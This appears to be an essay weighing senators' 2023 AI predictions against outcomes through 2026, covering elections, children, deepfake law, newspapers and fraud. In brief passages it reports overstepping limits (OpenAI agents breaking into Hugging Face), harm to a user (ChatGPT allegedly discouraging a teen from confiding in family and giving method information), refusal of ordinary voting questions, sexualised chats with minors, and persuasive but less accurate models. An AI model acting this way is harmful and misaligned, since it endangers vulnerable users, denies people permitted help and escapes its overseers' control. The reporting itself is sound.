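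An audit described in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) tested chatbots for errors like the invented polling place Klobuchar cited. Kevin Greene, a Princeton researcher, asked them when, where and how to vote and who was eligible. Some models refused to answer. Among the answers he got, accuracy was mostly about 92% to 95%, but it was consistently lower in Spanish. This supports Senator Alex Padilla's concern in 2023 that companies were neglecting languages other than English.

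An error rate of 5% to 8% is high for a question like "Where do I vote?", but only 8% of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. If each of them had asked one question about how to vote, roughly 0.4% to 0.6% of adults would have received a wrong answer. The share who were misled is probably smaller, because many will have asked about candidates instead, and some who got a wrong address will have checked it.

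False stories also spread without help from AI. On Election Day, thousands of accounts claimed that real power outages and machine errors were deliberate attempts to stop Republicans from voting, according to Open Measures' *After the Vote*. The rumors faded once President Trump said he was willing to accept the results.

### Did precautions or poor detection hide the harm?

Warnings can prevent the harm they describe, so a fairly quiet 2024 doesn't prove that the senators were wrong to worry. As a precaution, AI companies ran election "war rooms" before the midterms, according to Newton's *The frontier labs launch election war rooms* (2026). The fine for the Biden call may have deterred imitators. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that political consultants, influencers and other creators kept their use of AI obvious or flattering to limit damage to their reputations and the risk of legal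 trouble. This explanation differs from Kapoor and Narayanan's. If it is right, fakes were rare partly because people feared getting caught, and they could become common if that fear fades.

But Congress passed no law on the subject, so it deserves little credit for this. The precautions also didn't stop campaigns from spending $187 million in 2026.

The other reply is that researchers missed most of the fakes, and detection is certainly poor. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the chatbots consistently pushed back on election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognize AI-made images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves. The Turing Institute's Sam Stockwell said there was a "lack of evidence" that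 AI had changed a result, and asked for better access to social media companies' data (UKTN's *AI content amplified harmful narratives in year of elections, report claims* (2024)).

If WIRED's database recorded only one case in ten, the true total for 2024 would be about 780, in a year when more than 2 billion people voted. A fake also has to reach many people to change an election, and fact-checkers are most likely to notice fakes that spread widely. So the public fakes they missed probably didn't have a large effect.

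A database of known deepfakes would not include what Hawley was worried about, a private conversation in which a chatbot talks somebody out of their vote. Experiments show that chatbots can do this to some extent. Shortly before the 2024 election, Lin and colleagues had Americans discuss the candidates with an AI model that argued for one side. Likely Trump voters moved about four points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, and likely Harris voters moved about one and a half points toward Trump. Hackenburg and colleagues tested nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that tailoring the argument to the individual, the technique Hawley described, made it only slightly more persuasive. Including many factual claims had a much larger effect, and the most persuasive models also tended to be less accurate.

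These people had agreed to discuss politics with an AI. According to Bode and Groome, voters who do so on their own mostly want facts and seldom ask whom to vote for. Hawley's fear therefore cannot yet be confirmed or ruled out. The ability exists, but nobody has shown that a campaign has used it on a large scale, and researchers might not know if one had.

Klobuchar seems to have expected more false information than appeared in 2024. She was closer for 2026 on how much AI content campaigns produced, though she probably still overestimated its effect on voters. AI may also do damage that neither senator described. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reports experts' concern that voters will start to doubt real recordings. Marcus had told the 2023 hearing that lawyers were already seeing defendants claim in court that genuine evidence was made up.

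By the time of the hearing, Klobuchar had introduced a bill on AI in political advertising. It did not pass, and the country still had no federal law on AI in elections when Americans voted in 2026. More than half of the states had passed laws on political deepfakes by 2025, but a federal judge struck down two of California's that year, one on free-speech grounds.

### Children and chatbots

When senators talked about children in May 2023, they mostly meant social media, as in Graham's example of the bullying app. The exception was Ossoff, who asked about ChatGPT itself. Altman told him that users had to be 18, or at least 13 with a parent's permission, and that children got around such rules all the time. Ossoff warned that if the technology harmed children, he and his colleagues would "look very harshly" on it.

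Altman's main reassurance was that OpenAI didn't sell advertising and so had no reason to keep people hooked. He said the company was so short of computer chips that it would prefer people to use ChatGPT less. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT.

Marcus had already given the senators a more specific warning that morning. In his opening statement, he described a chatbot that seemed to have played a part in a person's suicide, and another that advised someone posing as a 13-year-old girl on how to hide from her parents a trip with a 31-year-old man. No senator asked him about either case.

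Nine months later, Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of intense conversations with a character on Character.AI, a service that lets users chat with invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in October 2024. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his suicide that April. They say ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information about methods. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying he got around its safeguards and ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

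That same month, Reuters published internal guidelines from Meta that had allowed its chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta called this a mistake and removed the passage. Hawley opened an investigation the next day. In 2023, the subject had taken up the last few minutes of one senator's turn, but on September 16, 2025, Hawley chaired a Senate hearing on chatbots at which Garcia and Raine's father testified.

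The lawsuits show what can happen but are a poor guide to how often it happens. About two-thirds of American teenagers used chatbots by late 2025, according to Pew, and roughly three in ten used one every day. With so many users, some young people who kill themselves will have talked to a chatbot beforehand, even if chatbots never make anyone worse. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people of all ages, had conversations each week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. For some of them, the chatbot may have been the only place they were willing to bring it up, so its answers matter, but the estimate doesn't measure whether those answers help or hurt.

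The senators at the 2023 hearing underestimated AI's effect on children. They were right that it could do harm, but they pictured a faster version of social media, with bullying, addictive feeds and predators. Hardly anyone there imagined that millions of teenagers would confide in the software itself.

Attention to this problem led to state laws. In October 2025, California passed a law that requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Every three hours, operators must also remind users they know are minors that they are talking to a machine. People harmed by a violation can sue. New York had passed a narrower law a few months earlier. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended chats, which was probably a larger change for its users than either law.

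In Congress, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025 to ban AI companions for minors. Hawley also joined Durbin on a bill to treat AI systems as products, so that people could sue in federal court over harm from defective ones. He had suggested nearly the same thing to Altman in 2023 ("Why don't we just let people sue you?"), and Altman had asked whether they couldn't already. Altman was at least partly right, since a federal judge let most of Garcia's case go ahead under existing law in May 2025. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with her and several other families in January 2026. Neither bill had become law by November 2026.

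### The Take It Down Act

Fake nude images were the one AI harm to children that Congress legislated on. Blumenthal had mentioned deepfakes and the harassment of women in his opening list of harms in 2023, but no senator asked about sexual images.

That October, a boy at a school in Aledo, Texas, used an app to turn photographs of his classmates into nudes and posted them on Snapchat. One of the classmates was Elliston Berry, who was 14. Berry's mother tried for months to have the pictures removed, and Snapchat took them down after the office of her senator, Ted Cruz, intervened. Cruz and Klobuchar then wrote the Take It Down Act. The Senate passed it unanimously, the House passed it 409 to 2, and President Trump signed it in May 2025.

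The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, whether the images are real or AI-made. Websites that host users' posts must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request, a duty that took effect in May 2026. Civil liberties groups objected that sites will delete lawful material to be safe because they have only 48 hours to decide.

This bill passed when so many others failed because it had a victim everyone could sympathize with, who lived in the sponsor's state, and because the first lady and several large technology companies supported it. Members could also vote for it without any opinion about how capable AI would become. The law punishes the people who publish the images and regulates the sites that host them, but it puts no duty on the companies whose AI produces them. This gap became obvious in January 2026, when users of Grok, the chatbot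 from Elon Musk's company xAI, made huge numbers of sexualized images of real women and some of minors. The Senate passed a bill that month to let victims sue.

### A third of newspapers by 2025

Klobuchar's figure came from Northwestern University's journalism school, which counts American newspapers every year. In 2022 its researchers predicted that by 2025 the country would have lost a third of the 8,891 newspapers it had in 2005, or about 2,960.

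The prediction Klobuchar repeated came true slightly early, and its figure for closures was a little too low. Northwestern had counted more than 3,200 lost papers by autumn 2024. A year later, fewer than 5,500 were left, bringing the total loss to nearly 40%.

She was using it to make a point about AI, however, and the evidence for that is much thinner. About 2,500 newspapers had closed by mid-2022, before ChatGPT existed, roughly three-quarters of all the closures by 2025. Papers were closing at about two a week in 2022, and 136 closed in the year before the 2025 count, or between two and three a week. If AI had made things "exponentially worse", as Klobuchar feared, closures should have sped up by more than that. Newspapers were closing before AI because their revenue had fallen, which Kapoor and Narayanan, like most people who study the subject, blame largely on readers and advertisers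 moving to social media and other websites.

AI may hurt newspapers more in the next few years. Pew found in 2025 that people click through to a website in about 8% of Google searches that show an AI summary, compared with 15% of those that don't. A paper that loses half its visitors from Google also loses the advertising revenue they brought in. But a paper can take years to go out of business, so the closures of 2025 mostly reflect older problems.

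Marcus also predicted at the hearing that unreliable machine-written news would crowd out real news. He cited NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, which had counted about 50 websites written by bots. By May 2025 it had found more than 1,200. Deck also points to an investigation by the news outlet Billy Penn of local news sites in Philadelphia and New Jersey. On one of them, at least three journalists had author pages with stories they hadn't written and photographs of other people. A paper with two employees has little time to check whether a freelancer is real. Ahmed describes how Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Some of the outlets published them.

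Klobuchar got the committee vote she wanted in June 2023, when the Judiciary Committee approved her newspaper bill 14 to 7. The bill never reached the Senate floor, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

### Harms that drew few questions

Several other harms were mentioned only briefly in May 2023 and have since grown. Blumenthal listed impersonation fraud among AI's dangers, but no senator pursued it. Less than a year later, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to criminals after a video call with deepfakes of his colleagues. Marcus brought up the energy used to train AI models, but nobody asked how much electricity the industry would use or who would pay for it. He also told Hirono that software agents with internet access frightened him. Three years later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.
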